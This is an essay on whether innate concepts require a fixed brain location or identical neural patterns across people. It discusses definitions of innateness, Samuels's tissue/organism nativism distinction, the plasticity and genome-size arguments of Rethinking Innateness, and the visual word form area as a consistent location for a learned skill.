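# Do innate concepts need fixed neural realisations? What brain location and shared activity patterns show about innateness

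## What it means for a concept to be innate and to be realised in a brain

Nativism is the view that many human concepts are either innate or acquired through innate learning systems specialised for particular subjects. Empiricism is the view that concepts come almost entirely from a few general-purpose learning systems that operate on experience. Plato, Descartes and Leibniz all defended innate ideas. For most of the dispute's history, neither side could look inside a living brain, but arguments about where a concept comes from now often start from facts about the brain, such as which region responds to faces, or how one region takes over another's work after an injury. Whether such facts bear on the dispute depends on what "innate" means and on what it is for a brain to realise a concept.

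### Concepts, contents and vehicles

Concepts are the parts that make up thoughts. A person needs the concept DOG (philosophers write concepts in capitals) both to believe that dogs bark and to wonder whether there is a dog in the garden. Most cognitive scientists take a concept to be a mental representation, an internal symbol that stands for something and can combine with other symbols. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) gives the example of Sue, who believes that Dave is taller than Cathy and that Cathy is taller than Ben, and infers that Dave is taller than Ben. On the representational view, her beliefs share parts such as DAVE, CATHY and TALLER, which helps explain how one belief can lead to the next.

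Some philosophers hold that the concept CAT is an ability, roughly the ability to tell cats from other things and to draw inferences about them. Others hold that concepts are abstract objects, the meanings of words, which exist whether or not anyone thinks them. The default view in cognitive science is that concepts are mental representations. This view makes the question about brains easiest to state, because a representation needs something physical to carry it.

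A concept's content is what it is about, and its vehicle is the physical thing that carries that content. Words have both too. The word "dog" has the same content whether it appears in ink, as a sound or as raised Braille dots, but its vehicle changes. The content of the concept DOG is dogs, and its vehicle is the brain state or activity that carries this content, which is called the concept's neural realisation.

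Christopher Peacocke, who takes concepts to be abstract objects, thinks that one concept may "receive different mental representations in different individuals", and he counts this as a reason against identifying concepts with representations. Defenders of the representational view reply by distinguishing types from tokens. Two speakers who say "chair" produce two sounds (tokens) of one word (the type), and in the same way two minds can hold two tokens of the representation CHAIR. This reply needs a rule for sorting tokens into types, which could appeal to content, to the part a representation plays in reasoning, or to physical form. The reply doesn't require the rule to appeal to physical form, so it allows two people to share a concept even if their representations differ physically, just as two printed copies of "chair" can differ in typeface.

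### Four accounts of innateness

Matteo Mameli and Patrick Bateson counted twenty-six candidate definitions of "innate" in the scientific and philosophical literature, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Distinction Between Innate and Acquired Characteristics* (2009). Four accounts of innateness matter most for concepts.

The oldest and simplest view is that innate means not learned. Ritchie, in *What's wrong with the minimal conception of innateness in cognitive science?*, defends this "minimal conception" against the complaint that nobody can say what learning is. He thinks we don't need a full theory of learning, only two conditions that any learning process must meet. It must take inputs that the environment causes, and it must follow some rule for generalising from the information in those inputs. His example of a process that fails the first condition comes from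 the visual system of mammals. Before visual experience can play any part, spontaneous bursts of activity called "retinal waves" sweep across the retina and fine-tune the layers of a relay station between the eyes and the visual cortex. The rewiring follows a recognised learning rule (roughly, cells that are active together strengthen their connections), but the activity starts inside the animal. The resulting structure is therefore unlearned and plausibly innate, even though neural activity shaped it.

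A standard objection to the minimal conception is Jerry Fodor's imaginary Latin pill, which rearranges the brain's chemistry so that whoever swallows it knows Latin. This knowledge isn't learned, but nobody would call it innate. Ritchie replies that psychologists use "innate" for what learning starts from, as opposed to what it produces, and that knowledge from a pill is neither. That seems a fair description of how psychologists use the word, but it means that "not learned" is not enough to define "innate" outside that context.

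Primitivism, which Fiona Cowie proposed as a reading of Fodor and Richard Samuels developed into a theory, holds that a psychological structure is innate if no psychological process, whether learning or any other, produces it. A belief that a child forms through perception or inference is therefore acquired. Neurobiology or molecular biology may still explain how an innate structure arises, but psychology takes it as a starting point. The retinal waves would serve as an example here too. The Latin pill is again a problem, so Samuels adds that an innate structure must arise in the normal course of development. Muhammad Ali Khalidi raises the further difficulty of adolescent depression, which is fairly common and may have a purely chemical explanation, though hardly anyone thinks it innate. Mallon and Weinberg (2006), in *Innateness as Closed Process Invariance*, object that primitivism relies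 heavily on a boundary between psychological and non-psychological processes that nobody has managed to draw.

Invariance accounts define innateness by how reliably a trait develops, not by whether it is learned. Elliott Sober calls a trait innate, for a given set of genes, if it emerges across a whole range of environments. André Ariew explains innateness as canalisation, a term from the biologist C. H. Waddington, who pictured development as a ball rolling down a valley. The deeper the valley, the harder it is to knock the ball into another one, and the more innate the trait. For example, some songbirds produce their species' typical song even when raised in silence, while others need a tutor of their own kind.

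Invariance accounts count too many traits as innate. Practically everybody believes that water is wet, but they learn it by encountering water. Ariew's own example against the simple version is a gut bacterium that most people carry but pick up from food and drink. A trait can also be buffered against some parts of the environment and not others. Male cowbirds need little exposure to other males' songs to sing properly, but females' responses affect what they sing, so the song looks innate with respect to males' songs but not with respect to females' responses.

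Mallon and Weinberg keep the invariance condition and add one about the process that produces the trait. On their account, a trait is innate to the extent that the organism would develop it across normal environments and its proximal cause is a closed process, meaning one that can yield only a narrow range of outcomes whatever the environment. The process that lays out the human body is closed. A harsh enough environment may stop arms from forming, but it will almost never make them form in unusual places. General learning is wide open because it can produce any number of different beliefs, so the belief that water is wet is not innate. Both conditions matter. In humans, chromosomes normally determine physical sex by a closed process and in nearly all environments, so it is innate. In many reptiles, the temperature of the egg helps determine sex. The process is still closed because it has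 few possible outcomes, but the result varies with the environment, so it is not innate.

On this account, if Noam Chomsky is right that humans have a special device for acquiring language, that device is an open process, because it produces knowledge of Japanese in one community and of Portuguese in another. A child's knowledge of Japanese is then not innate, though the device itself may be.

All four accounts place conditions on a trait's history, or on what would have happened in other surroundings. None mentions a brain location or a pattern of activity. The same is true of the eight definitions that Mameli and Bateson kept on their shortlist, which concern properties such as reliable appearance at a stage of life, insensitivity to particular changes, and evolution by natural selection. If a bird from a species that needs a tutor and a bird from a species that doesn't sang the same song,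 using matching cells that fired in the same order, the first bird's song would still be learned and the second bird's innate.

Mallon and Weinberg's account comes closest to including facts about the brain in a definition of innateness. They need a way to tell developmental processes apart, and they suggest that distinct physiological mechanisms might be one way. Physiology can therefore matter to whether a trait is innate, but the relevant physiology is that of the process that builds the trait, not the finished trait's location in the brain.

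### What nativists and empiricists disagree about

Empiricists and nativists both accept that the mind has innate structure and that it learns. A mind with no innate structure could not learn, and the philosopher W. V. Quine remarked that even the behaviourist is "cheerfully up to his neck in innate mechanisms". Laurence and Margolis (2015), in *Concept Nativism and Neural Plasticity*, argue that the two sides disagree about what kind of innate structure underlies the acquisition of concepts. On an empiricist view, the same general-purpose systems produce concepts of agents and of number, and the concepts differ because the child's experience of agents differs from the child's experience of quantities. On a nativist view, there may be one innate system for agents and another for number, and the difference between the concepts comes as much from the systems as from the experience.

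Innate systems are often learning systems. An innate system for food, for example, might help a child learn which local things to eat. No serious nativist or empiricist thinks that the concept PASTA is innate. Evidence that a child learned a concept therefore does not by itself refute nativism, because the learning may have been specialised from the start.

In *Concepts, Core Knowledge, and the Rationalism-Empiricism Debate*, Margolis and Laurence (2024) describe the dispute between nativism (which they now prefer to call "rationalism") and empiricism as a dispute about the acquisition base. This is the collection of psychological structures from which a person ultimately acquires every concept, and which are not themselves acquired through learning or any other psychological process. Empiricists think the base contains mostly sensory and motor representations and general-purpose learning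 mechanisms. Nativists add abstract representations and mechanisms specialised for particular domains. So the dispute does not depend on whether any concepts are innate in a strict sense. For example, the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke posits six innate "core knowledge" systems in infants, whose representations are too inflexible to count as concepts on some philosophers' definitions. Her theory is still nativist because it includes these systems in the acquisition base.

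Critics of nativism describe the disagreement in similar terms. Karmiloff-Smith, Plunkett and colleagues (1998), in *What Does It Mean to Claim that Something Is 'Innate'?*, assume that genes and environment both contribute, and argue that theories differ sharply over how rich and how domain-specific the innate part is. They belong to the tradition that became neuroconstructivism, which holds that representations in the cortex emerge gradually from activity, experience and weak initial biases.

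Positions on both sides vary in strength. Jesse Prinz holds that there is no innate domain-specific knowledge, while Timothy Rogers and James McClelland allow a handful of exceptions, such as a liking for fat and sugar. At the other extreme, Fodor's radical concept nativism holds that nearly every concept expressed by a single word is innate, including CARBURETOR. Rule and Piantadosi (2025) trace the argument for this view through several versions in *The End of Radical Concept Nativism*.

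1. Learning a concept means forming hypotheses and testing them against experience.
2. A learner can test a hypothesis only if the learner can already represent it. Someone who works out that a "dax" is anything small or red must already have SMALL, RED and OR.
3. Experience can therefore tell a learner which combination of existing concepts fits the facts, but it cannot supply a concept that has no simpler parts.
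4. Most single-word concepts have no simpler parts.
5. So most of them are innate, and experience merely triggers them.

Rule and Piantadosi attack the fourth step, arguing that concepts must have internal computational structure. They also deny that having a concept is all-or-nothing, and they doubt that human learners have any theoretical expressive power left to gain. Laurence and Margolis object to the conclusion, because carburettors are recent and it is hard to see how people could have had the concept without using it for most of history. They report that Fodor later gave up the view, though he still denied that anyone learns concepts and looked for other ways people might acquire them. Fodor is an outlier even among nativists, so evidence that CARBURETOR is not innate is not evidence against nativism in general. Laurence and Margolis devote the last part of their own nativist book,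 *The Building Blocks of Thought* (2024), to arguing against him.

### Four grains of neural realisation

The phrase "the same neural realisation" is about as slippery as "innate". It can refer to at least four things, from coarse to fine.

- **A region.** A concept or skill depends on, or activates, a particular patch of the brain. The fusiform face area, a patch on the underside of the temporal lobe that responds strongly to faces, is the best-known case.
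- **A set of regions.** Several patches work together, and the function belongs to the combination. Any one of them may also take part in other functions with other partners.
- **An activity pattern.** Within a region or across several, some locations or neurons are more active and others less. The pattern is the whole list of these activity levels, and two concepts may activate the same region with different patterns.
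- **A single cell.** One identifiable neuron responds to one kind of content.

Two brains can match at a coarse grain but differ at a finer one. For example, two people's brains may both respond to faces in the fusiform gyrus, but with activity patterns that do not match location by location. Even if the patterns match at the resolution of a brain scanner, the neurons may not correspond one to one. A claim that a concept "has the same neural basis in everyone" is therefore incomplete until someone specifies the grain. Philosophers call it multiple realisation when physically different states carry the same mental state, and whether a case qualifies also depends on the grain.

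### Three inferences from brain to innateness

Three ways of reasoning carry most of the traffic between brain findings and claims about innateness.

1. "Localised, so innate."
2. "Movable or plastic, so not innate."
3. "Innate only if the pattern is the same in everyone."

None of them follows from the definitions above, so each needs a further premise.

Inferring that a concept or skill is innate because it is localised in the brain assumes that learning would not put it in the same specialised place in most people. The inference may appeal to people partly because it is intuitive. Northeastern University (2021) reports that the psychologist Iris Berent found people more inclined to call an ability innate if they think of it as rooted in the brain rather than the mind. However, the evidence is mixed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a survey by Joshua Knobe and Samuels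 in which one group read that birds learn their song and another read about the same process in neurological terms. The two groups gave much the same judgments about innateness. The assumption about learning is also open to challenge. Elman and colleagues, in *Rethinking Innateness* (1996), suggest that general-purpose means probably achieve most specialised outcomes in higher cognition. If that is right, a specialised region in an adult could well be the product of general-purpose learning.

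Theorists more often infer that a concept is not innate because its neural realisation is movable or plastic. Laurence and Margolis respond to this inference because, they say, many suppose that the brain's plasticity undermines nativism about concepts. Plasticity is change in neural organisation or function in response to experience, deprivation or injury. The inference assumes that an innate structure would be tied to one piece of tissue, so if other tissue can do the job, nothing innate was guiding it. But an innate developmental process might be able to build its product in more than one place, and tissue might change its function within limits set by its initial organisation.

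The claim that a concept is innate only if its neural pattern is the same in everyone depends on the premise that development holds the pattern itself constant, rather than the content or the capacity. This premise is much stronger than anything in the four accounts of innateness. It is needed to get from a shared trait to a shared neural pattern. The claim's starting point is reasonable, since people tend to see traits shared by all members of a species as innate. In surveys on birdsong, Paul Griffiths and his colleagues found that typicality alone made people more likely to judge a trait innate.

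### When a finding counts as evidence

An inference can fail as a proof and still give some support. Laurence and Margolis stress that arguments for nativism are inferences to the best explanation, and that proofs have no more place here than in other disputes about how the mind works. What is needed is a way to say how much support a finding gives, and the odds form of Bayes' rule does this:

*posterior odds = prior odds × P(evidence if innate) / P(evidence if learned)*

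The prior odds are how many times more likely one considers the concept to be innate than learned, before seeing the evidence. The fraction compares how probable the finding is if the concept is innate with how probable it is if the concept is learned. If the fraction is 1, the finding does not change the odds, however striking it is.

Everybody believes that water is wet, but this is weak evidence that the belief is innate, because everybody encounters water and could have learned it. The probability that everybody would have the belief is close to 1 whether it is innate or learned, so the ratio of the two probabilities is also close to 1. A bird that sings its species' song after being raised in silence provides much stronger evidence. If, to use made-up numbers, this would happen nine times in ten if the song were innate and once in a hundred if the bird had to learn it from a tutor, the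 ratio is 90, and even odds become 90 to 1 in favour of innateness.

Human cases are rarely so clear, but some are similar. Ritchie discusses a study by Jeffrey Lidz and colleagues of the word "one". In "I'll play with this red ball and you can play with that one", an adult takes "one" to stand for "red ball", which shows that the adult treats those two words as a unit. The researchers searched records of adults' speech to children and found that only 0.02% of the sentences in which "one" referred back to something were informative about this. Yet 18-month-olds' looking times suggested that they already understood the word as adults do. That would be surprising if the children had only general-purpose learning and this input, but less surprising if they had a system specialised for language. How far the fraction departs from 1 depends on whether general-purpose learning could have used other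 clues, and people dispute how to interpret such results.

The example also shows that "innate" and "learned" are often the wrong pair of hypotheses to put into the formula. The children certainly learned English, and nativists and empiricists disagree about whether the system they learned it with was special-purpose. For that dispute, the two probabilities should be conditional on the system being special-purpose and on its not being so. Ritchie makes the same point about the fusiform face area. Nearly everyone agrees that seeing faces well takes experience, but they disagree about whether the region is specialised for faces or for any category of that visual kind that a person has had enough practice with.

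Prior odds matter too. Laurence and Margolis complain that some empiricists treat their own view as the default, which nativists must overturn with something close to proof. In the formula, this means starting with very long odds against nativism. Both sides make factual claims about the mind, so neither is entitled to such favourable odds without an argument.

Suppose that a concept activates the same region in nine adults out of ten. We might expect this result if the concept is innate, but we also need to know how likely it would be if people had learned the concept. We can't estimate that by studying this concept alone, so we have to study concepts and skills that people have certainly learned. A consistent location is good evidence of innateness if the locations of those learned concepts and skills vary from person to person, but it is hardly any evidence if their locations are consistent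 too.

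## The argument from plastic cortex against innate representations, and Samuels's reply

*Rethinking Innateness* makes the most detailed case for inferring from the cortex's plasticity that mental representations are not innate. Its six authors worked with connectionist models, which are artificial networks of simple units joined by weighted connections, and trained them on things that children learn, such as the English past tense. Although they rejected innate representations, they did not believe that the mind starts out blank, and they pointed out that every connectionist model has some structure before training.

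### Three kinds of innate constraint

The book distinguishes three levels at which something innate could constrain how a mind develops. *Innateness and Emergentism* (Bates, Elman and colleagues, 1998), a shorter statement by the same six people, ranks the levels by how much information the genes would have to supply, with representations needing the most. It defines each level for both brains and artificial networks.

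| Constraint | In a brain | In an artificial network |
|---|---|---|
| Representational | Fine-grained connections between cortical neurons | Weights on the connections between units |
| Architectural: single units | Types of neuron, firing thresholds, neurotransmitters | Activation function, learning rule, learning rate |
| Architectural: local | Number and thickness of layers, density of cells, type of circuit | Number of layers, units per layer, feedback units |
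| Architectural: global | Pathways into, out of and between regions | Links between sub-networks |
| Timing ("chronotopic") | Schedules of cell division, of synapse growth and pruning, and of the senses' development | Order of the training data, growth of the network, changes in learning rate |

Timing is the least obvious of these, and one of Jeffrey Elman's experiments shows how much it can affect learning. He trained a network to guess the next word in sentences from an artificial grammar, some with clauses nested inside other clauses. The network learned the grammar only if he gave it simple sentences first and complex ones later. Children hear some complex sentences from the beginning, so Elman then presented the full mixture throughout, but started with a network whose memory faded quickly and lengthened the memory step by step. At first the network could learn only from short strings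 of words, but it eventually mastered the whole grammar. Its starting weights held no knowledge of grammar. If children's memory grows in a similar way, the schedule of growth could be innate even though the grammar is not.

Elman (1999) calls an outcome innate if one or more of these levels significantly constrain it, given the inputs the environment can be expected to supply. On that definition, an outcome can be innate without any innate representation. *Rethinking Innateness* accepts this consequence, holding that architecture and timing might strongly favour a particular piece of knowledge without making the knowledge itself innate. A nativist told that architecture and timing reliably lead children to the concept AGENT might think the book had refuted very little.

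### From plastic cortex to no innate representations

The argument has five steps.

1. Mental activity is brain activity, and the pattern of synapses (the junctions between neurons) is the main thing that determines brain activity.
2. A piece of higher-level knowledge is therefore a particular fine-grained pattern of connections in the cortex.
3. So the knowledge is innate only if development fixes that pattern before experience.
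4. In fact, the input that a cortical area receives largely determines its fine-grained connections.
5. So there is probably no innate higher-level knowledge.

The authors themselves say "probably". They allow that an organism could have innate representations in this sense, and Karmiloff-Smith and colleagues name one that does, the worm *C. elegans*, whose connections are laid out in advance. Their case against innate representations in humans rests on evidence from the vertebrate cortex. Step 3 also has support from a nativist. Steven Pinker, a leading defender of an innate language faculty, locates innate knowledge of grammar in the brain's "microcircuitry", and Bates and colleagues agree that it would have to be there if it existed.

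For step 4 they cite evidence from experiments and brain injuries. Auditory cortex develops maps of the visual field if surgeons redirect input from the eye to it. Plugs of cortex transplanted to another area develop representations suited to the input they receive there. If a researcher alters the body surface of an infant rat, the map of the body in its cortex changes to match. When infant monkeys lose the lower temporal cortex on both sides, the visual system that normally tracks where things are takes over recognising what they are. Human infants with left-hemisphere damage that would permanently impair an adult's language grow up to speak within the normal range.

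Bates and colleagues also report evidence that plasticity has limits. Cortex transplanted from a touch area to a visual area develops visual maps but still expresses the chemicals of a touch area. Primary visual cortex is unusually dense with cells, and this density seems to be set while the neurons are forming, before any input arrives. Neurons also migrate to particular destinations. They conclude that areas of cortex differ from the outset in how they compute, and that "the game is rigged from the beginning" in favour of some brain plans. They count all of this as architecture, since none of it seems detailed enough to amount to knowledge.

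### Tissue nativism and organism nativism

Richard Samuels, the philosopher who later developed primitivism, replied to the book in *Mind & Language* in 1998, and Karmiloff-Smith and four of her co-authors on the book answered him in the same issue. Samuels distinguishes "tissue nativism", the claim that certain groups of brain cells are innately destined to carry certain representations, from "organism nativism", which is about the whole creature. Organism nativism claims that, for some types of representation, "it's innately specified that we all possess tokens of that type" (quoted in Japola-DesVergnes 2013, *No more Mad-dog Concept Nativism*). Samuels thinks that present-day nativists, including Fodor, hold only the claim about organisms. His reason is that nearly all of them accept multiple realisation, so they can't think that a type of representation belongs to one type of neural state.

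The difference is one of logical order, which is easiest to see with a single concept:

- *Tissue nativism:* there is a piece of tissue that will carry MOTHER in every normal environment.
- *Organism nativism:* in every normal environment, there will be some piece of tissue that carries MOTHER.

The claim about tissue implies the claim about organisms, but not the reverse. Honeybees provide a parallel. A healthy colony reliably has a queen, yet no larva is destined to be one, because workers can turn almost any young female larva into a queen by feeding it the right diet. Moving larvae between cells could show that their fate depends on their food, but it would not show that colonies have queens only by accident.

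Samuels's distinction shows a gap in step 3. Even if a particular pattern of connections makes the thought possible whenever someone thinks of a dog, it follows only that each person's token of DOG has some neural pattern. The type DOG need not have a single pattern that development must produce in everybody if the concept is innate. Similarly, when a transplanted plug of cortex adopts a new function, this shows that the plug's function was not fixed in advance, but it leaves open whether the animal was bound to develop that function somewhere in its brain.

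Samuels also replies, according to Karmiloff-Smith and colleagues, by citing a common definition on which a characteristic is genetically determined if organisms with the same gene variants develop it in all standard environments. On this definition, an experiment that changes the standard environment can't refute nativism, because the nativist made no prediction about such conditions. Karmiloff-Smith and colleagues complain that this makes "environment" a slippery notion, and they are right, because a nativist can dismiss any awkward experiment as abnormal unless somebody says in advance which environments are standard. The definition is also an invariance account, and by 2002 Samuels himself was criticising such accounts for ignoring the process that produces the trait, though his point about tissue and organisms doesn't depend on this definition.

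Karmiloff-Smith and colleagues have two objections to the distinction itself. The first is that tissue nativism is not a straw man, since studies of brain-damaged adults regularly treat the specialisation of an area as support for nativism. The nativist statements quoted in *Rethinking Innateness* vary more than this suggests. Alan Leslie describes the mechanism for understanding other minds as essentially innate and "in some sense, a specific part of the brain". Susan Carey and Elizabeth Spelke write of innate systems of knowledge with core principles, and don't mention tissue. The book concedes that the nativists it quotes on cognition never spell out a neural mechanism, and that some of their claims might survive if restated in terms of architecture and timing.

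Their other objection is that organism nativism is too underspecified to be scientifically useful, because it leaves out how genes lead to the finished trait. This doesn't justify step 3, since a vague claim can be true, but nativists do need to explain how that development happens.

### What the organism must contain if no tissue is committed

A bee colony can produce a queen even though no larva is predestined to become one, because the workers feed some larvae differently from others. Similarly, if no patch of cortex is destined to carry the concept MOTHER, something else in the organism must cause some patch to carry it, and an organism nativist should be able to say what that might be.

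One candidate is whatever supplies the cortex with its input. The transplant experiments show that a plug of tissue takes its role from its input, but that input need not come from the animal's experience of the world. Some of it comes from other parts of the brain, and some, like retinal waves, arises inside the body. Karmiloff-Smith and colleagues accept that some constraints on the large-scale wiring into and out of cortex don't depend on activity. An innate process could therefore lay down pathways and produce internal signals that give uncommitted cortex its function. Step 4 is evidence against innateness only to the extent that the decisive input comes from outside the animal and the animal learns from it.

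*Rethinking Innateness* illustrates this division of labour with a model of imprinting, the process by which a newly hatched chick becomes attached to an object. The model pairs a "subcortical" system that has a rough bias with a "cortical" system that learns but has no commitment of its own, and imprinting requires both. Such a bias may contain little. This one directs learning to a suitable object, but the chick still has to learn what its mother looks like. Bates and colleagues doubt that biases of this sort could hold anything as detailed as a grammar, so nativists who claim rich innate content need a richer source for it.

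Another candidate is a developmental process that reaches the same result from many starting points. Karmiloff-Smith and colleagues describe a network that starts with random weights but whose connections and learning rule drive it to one target configuration, whatever activity it undergoes. They admit that such a system would blur the line between architectural and representational innateness, since the environment would only trigger adjustments that were already specified. They reply that nobody had shown that any cortical system at the cognitive level works this way. This is a reasonable demand for evidence, but it makes the dispute depend on how cortex reaches its final state, which experiments that only move tissue can't settle.

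Bates and colleagues make fun of a third possibility, that the genes for language wander about in search of a friendly place to build a language organ. Every cell contains the whole genome, and they acknowledge that the master gene for the eye can produce eyes in unusual places. But they treat this as an exception in which physical constants dictate the shape of what gets built, and they insist that genes otherwise act in particular places at particular times. They conclude that an innate ability must have a definite location in the brain. Genes do act locally, but they can do so in more than one location. The eye is an awkward exception for them because it proves that a developmental programme can be carried out in tissue that doesn't usually carry it out.

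Direct genetic evidence would help organism nativists more than any of this. A mutation that removed one kind of representation and left the rest intact would suggest that the genome contributes something specific to that kind, wherever in the brain it sits. For a few years the KE family in London seemed to provide such a case. Many of its members had an inherited language disorder, and Myrna Gopnik reported in 1990 that they lacked the rules for regular endings, as in "kissed", but kept irregular forms such as "went". Her comparison rested on four verbs. When Faraneh Vargha-Khadem and colleagues tested the family more fully, the affected members did worse than their relatives on 12 of 13 language tests and had trouble with both regular and irregular forms. They also scored about 20 points lower on both verbal and nonverbal IQ, and had great difficulty moving their mouths and tongues on request.

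Bates and colleagues conclude that a genetic disorder supports an innate language faculty only if it affects language in isolation. They compare such a disorder to an elbow injury, which ruins a person's tennis even though the elbow is not an organ for tennis. The comparison works against Gopnik's reading of the case, but the requirement is too strict as a general rule. Most genes have several functions, so a gene that helped to build a specialised language system would probably help to build other things too.

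### Counting the genome's information

In *Innateness and Emergentism*, Bates and colleagues argue from the numbers of synapses and genes as well as from plasticity. The human brain has about 10<sup>14</sup> synapses, and they put the genome at about a million genes, of which at most 20 to 30% help to build the nervous system. Later counts reduced the number of protein-coding genes to roughly 20,000, which makes the mismatch look worse. But bits are a better unit than genes for this comparison, because one gene can influence many connections.

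The genome has about 3 × 10<sup>9</sup> letters, each carrying two bits because there are four possible letters. Specifying a connection individually means identifying its target neuron among roughly 10<sup>11</sup>.

*capacity of the genome ≈ 3 × 10<sup>9</sup> × 2 = 6 × 10<sup>9</sup> bits*

*cost of one synapse ≈ log<sub>2</sub>(10<sup>11</sup>) ≈ 37 bits*

*cost of all synapses ≈ 10<sup>14</sup> × 37 = 3.7 × 10<sup>15</sup> bits*

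A full list of the brain's synapses would be about 600,000 times too long to fit in the genome. Humans therefore cannot have an innate wiring plan that specifies every synapse separately, and the difference is too large for better estimates to change this.

Bates and colleagues also cite the philosopher Paul Churchland's calculation that, if each synapse can take ten strengths, the brain has more possible states of connection than the universe has particles. This adds little to their argument. Three hundred on-off switches also have more possible states than there are particles in the observable universe, but describing one of those states takes only 300 bits. Allowing ten strengths raises the information needed to describe a synapse from about 37 bits to about 40.

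Nativists about particular concepts don't need the genome to list every connection in the brain. Bates and colleagues allow that innate knowledge might take up only a fraction of the brain's possible states. That fraction could be sizeable even if genes had to specify connections one by one. Bates and colleagues report that humans share about 98% of their genes with their nearest primate relatives. Suppose, crudely, that 2% of the genome's letters were free for distinctively human wiring. That would be 1.2 × 10<sup>8</sup> bits, enough to specify some three million connections. Nobody knows how many connections a concept takes, so the calculation can't show that three million would be too few.

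Specifying each connection separately is in any case the method that requires the most information. "Connect each cell to its nearest neighbours" is a short instruction that fixes any number of connections, and researchers have built artificial networks from compressed "genomes" on the same principle. Bates and colleagues object that genes can't combine as freely as letters of the alphabet, because they act within tight chemical and spatial limits and reuse arrangements that are millions of years old. These constraints restrict which patterns genes can produce, but not how many connections one rule can govern.

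The calculation has least force against organism nativism, which doesn't require any particular wiring. Suppose that a fraction *f* of all possible wirings would give a brain the concept MOTHER. The information needed to get into that group, without choosing a member of it, is

*log<sub>2</sub>(1/f) bits.*

If only one wiring in 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> would do, specifying a suitable one takes a million bits, or one six-thousandth of the genome's capacity. The fraction of wirings that would do, *f*, is unknown, and a genome with enough capacity for the information might still be unable to use it. But although the genome can't specify every synapse, a concept could still be innate and depend on different wirings in different brains. Either chance or learning can settle the details that the genome leaves open. Similarly, the genome doesn't specify the position of each capillary, yet everyone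 grows a circulatory system.

Karmiloff-Smith and colleagues reject Samuels's analogies of this kind with the body. They say that an infant's head and body change only in size, whereas the fine circuits of the cortex go on developing for years, which gives the environment time to play an active part. This is a good reason to expect more learning in the cortex than in a blood vessel, but it doesn't restore the argument from numbers.

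### Whether Fodor's nativism needs fixed patterns

Japola-DesVergnes thinks that Samuels is too lenient on Fodor. She distinguishes two versions of tissue nativism. In one, particular cells are predetermined to do a particular job, such as vision. In the other, which she calls "neural nativism", particular representations are wired into the brain in advance, each as a specific pattern of connections in a specific place. She argues that Fodor's radical concept nativism needs neural nativism, whether or not Fodor would agree. Fodor holds that a concept is a physical symbol in the brain, that different concepts are different symbols, and that experience can trigger a concept only if the concept is already there. She concludes that for every concept without parts, a particular neural pattern must already exist, and its meaning must come from natural selection.

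She does not find this credible. Her example is RIPSTICK, the concept of a recent kind of skateboard, which raises the same difficulty as CARBURETOR. Brains that could form new patterns as needed would have served our ancestors better than brains with a stock of ready-made patterns. She also objects that organism nativism is too weak to capture what Fodor means. If it is only the view that people will acquire certain concepts, given their biology and the world they live in, then "Fodor is a nativist, but so is almost everybody else".

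The complaint that organism nativism is too weak is fair. Everyone also comes to believe that water is wet, so organism nativism has to add that people don't learn the concept from their surroundings. Her claim that Fodor is committed to neural nativism is less secure. If DOG is already in every newborn brain, then each newborn has some physical state that carries it, but Fodor's physicalism doesn't require the same state in the same place in all of them. The trouble with RIPSTICK comes from the concept's history, since it would be just as hard to believe that evolution had supplied it if every brain stored it differently.

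Japola-DesVergnes then says that innateness requires neither a specified location nor identical neural patterns across individuals. This fits poorly with the demand she makes of Fodor, and it doesn't count against more modest nativists. She offers Fodor the alternative that people are innately disposed to enlist "some or other symbol of the brain-code" to stand for ripsticks. An organism nativist could say the same of MOTHER or AGENT, provided that the disposition was specialised for that concept and didn't come from a general ability to form new concepts.

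### Neuroconstructivism since 1998

In 1997, Steven Quartz and Terrence Sejnowski published a "constructivist manifesto" (abstract reprinted in *Continuing Commentary*, 2000), which made a proposal close to neuroconstructivism. They held that neural growth and activity derived from the environment together build the cortex's ability to represent things. They emphasised growth, whereas Bates and colleagues put more weight on early overproduction of neurons and synapses, followed by competition that eliminates the unsuccessful ones.

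Mareschal, Thomas and Johnson give a recent statement of the neuroconstructivist view in *New Developments in Neuroconstructivism*. Mark Johnson also co-wrote *Rethinking Innateness*. The chapter takes a position between nativists who believe in hard-wired brain states and innate, isolated modules, and empiricists who think that any patch of cortex could do any job equally well. According to the chapter, newborn cortex has small regional differences in cell types, firing thresholds and density of synapses. These make an area "domain-relevant", or better suited to some kinds of input than to others. As the area handles more of that input and competes with its neighbours, it can become specialised for one domain, or even modular. The brain's large-scale connections, the child's body and social world, and the child's own choice of what to explore all influence the outcome.

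Mareschal and colleagues also reject the idea that a concept is a self-contained symbol. In their example, a child who learns about Dalmatians adds a small amount to an existing network of knowledge about dogs, and the addition makes no sense without the rest. They therefore warn that brain-imaging researchers who subtract the activity for other dogs from the activity for Dalmatians will find a small "Dalmatian area", because they have subtracted most of what represents a Dalmatian. This warning applies to findings that depend on such subtractions, but it has less force where damage to a small area removes one ability and spares others.

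If concepts are built piecemeal like this, each person's neural patterns will depend on what that person already knew, which makes neural nativism even harder to believe. Organism nativism doesn't depend on neural nativism. Neuroconstructivists and organism nativists can agree that no patch of cortex encodes a concept from the start, that development is biased from the start, and that adults end up with specialised areas. They disagree about how narrow the initial biases are.

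In his review of *Rethinking Innateness*, the philosopher Andy Clark suggested that if evolution favoured a bias in architecture or timing because it helped people learn language, the bias deserves to be called language-specific even if it affects other skills too. Karmiloff-Smith and colleagues replied that having the tools to discover something is different from knowing it beforehand. A network with feedback connections is well suited to sequences of words, but it can process other things, and it becomes specialised for language only when trained on language. Their distinction holds for a tool as general as feedback connections, but it becomes harder to draw as the tools get narrower. A system that in any normal childhood could discover only one concept would be close to what many nativists mean by an innate concept.

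## The reading area: a consistent location for a learned skill

Nobody is born able to read, and many people never learn. Those who do learn use much the same small patch of brain, the visual word form area. It lies in a groove on the underside of the left hemisphere, towards the back and near the area that responds to faces. Reading is a good test of whether a localised ability must be innate, because we already know that people learn it.

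### How consistent the location is

Dehaene and Cohen (2011), in *The unique role of the visual word form area in reading*, review a decade of research on the area. They report that it becomes active in the same place, to within a few millimetres, whenever literate people read. Readers of alphabets, Japanese kana (in which each character stands for a syllable) and Chinese all use the same site, and the direction of the script makes little difference.

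Damage to the site can cause pure alexia, in which people lose the ability to read efficiently but can still speak, understand speech and write. Some patients cannot name a single letter but easily recognise faces, objects and even Arabic numerals. After surgeons removed a tiny piece of tissue there, one patient began to read letter by letter, so longer words took longer to read.

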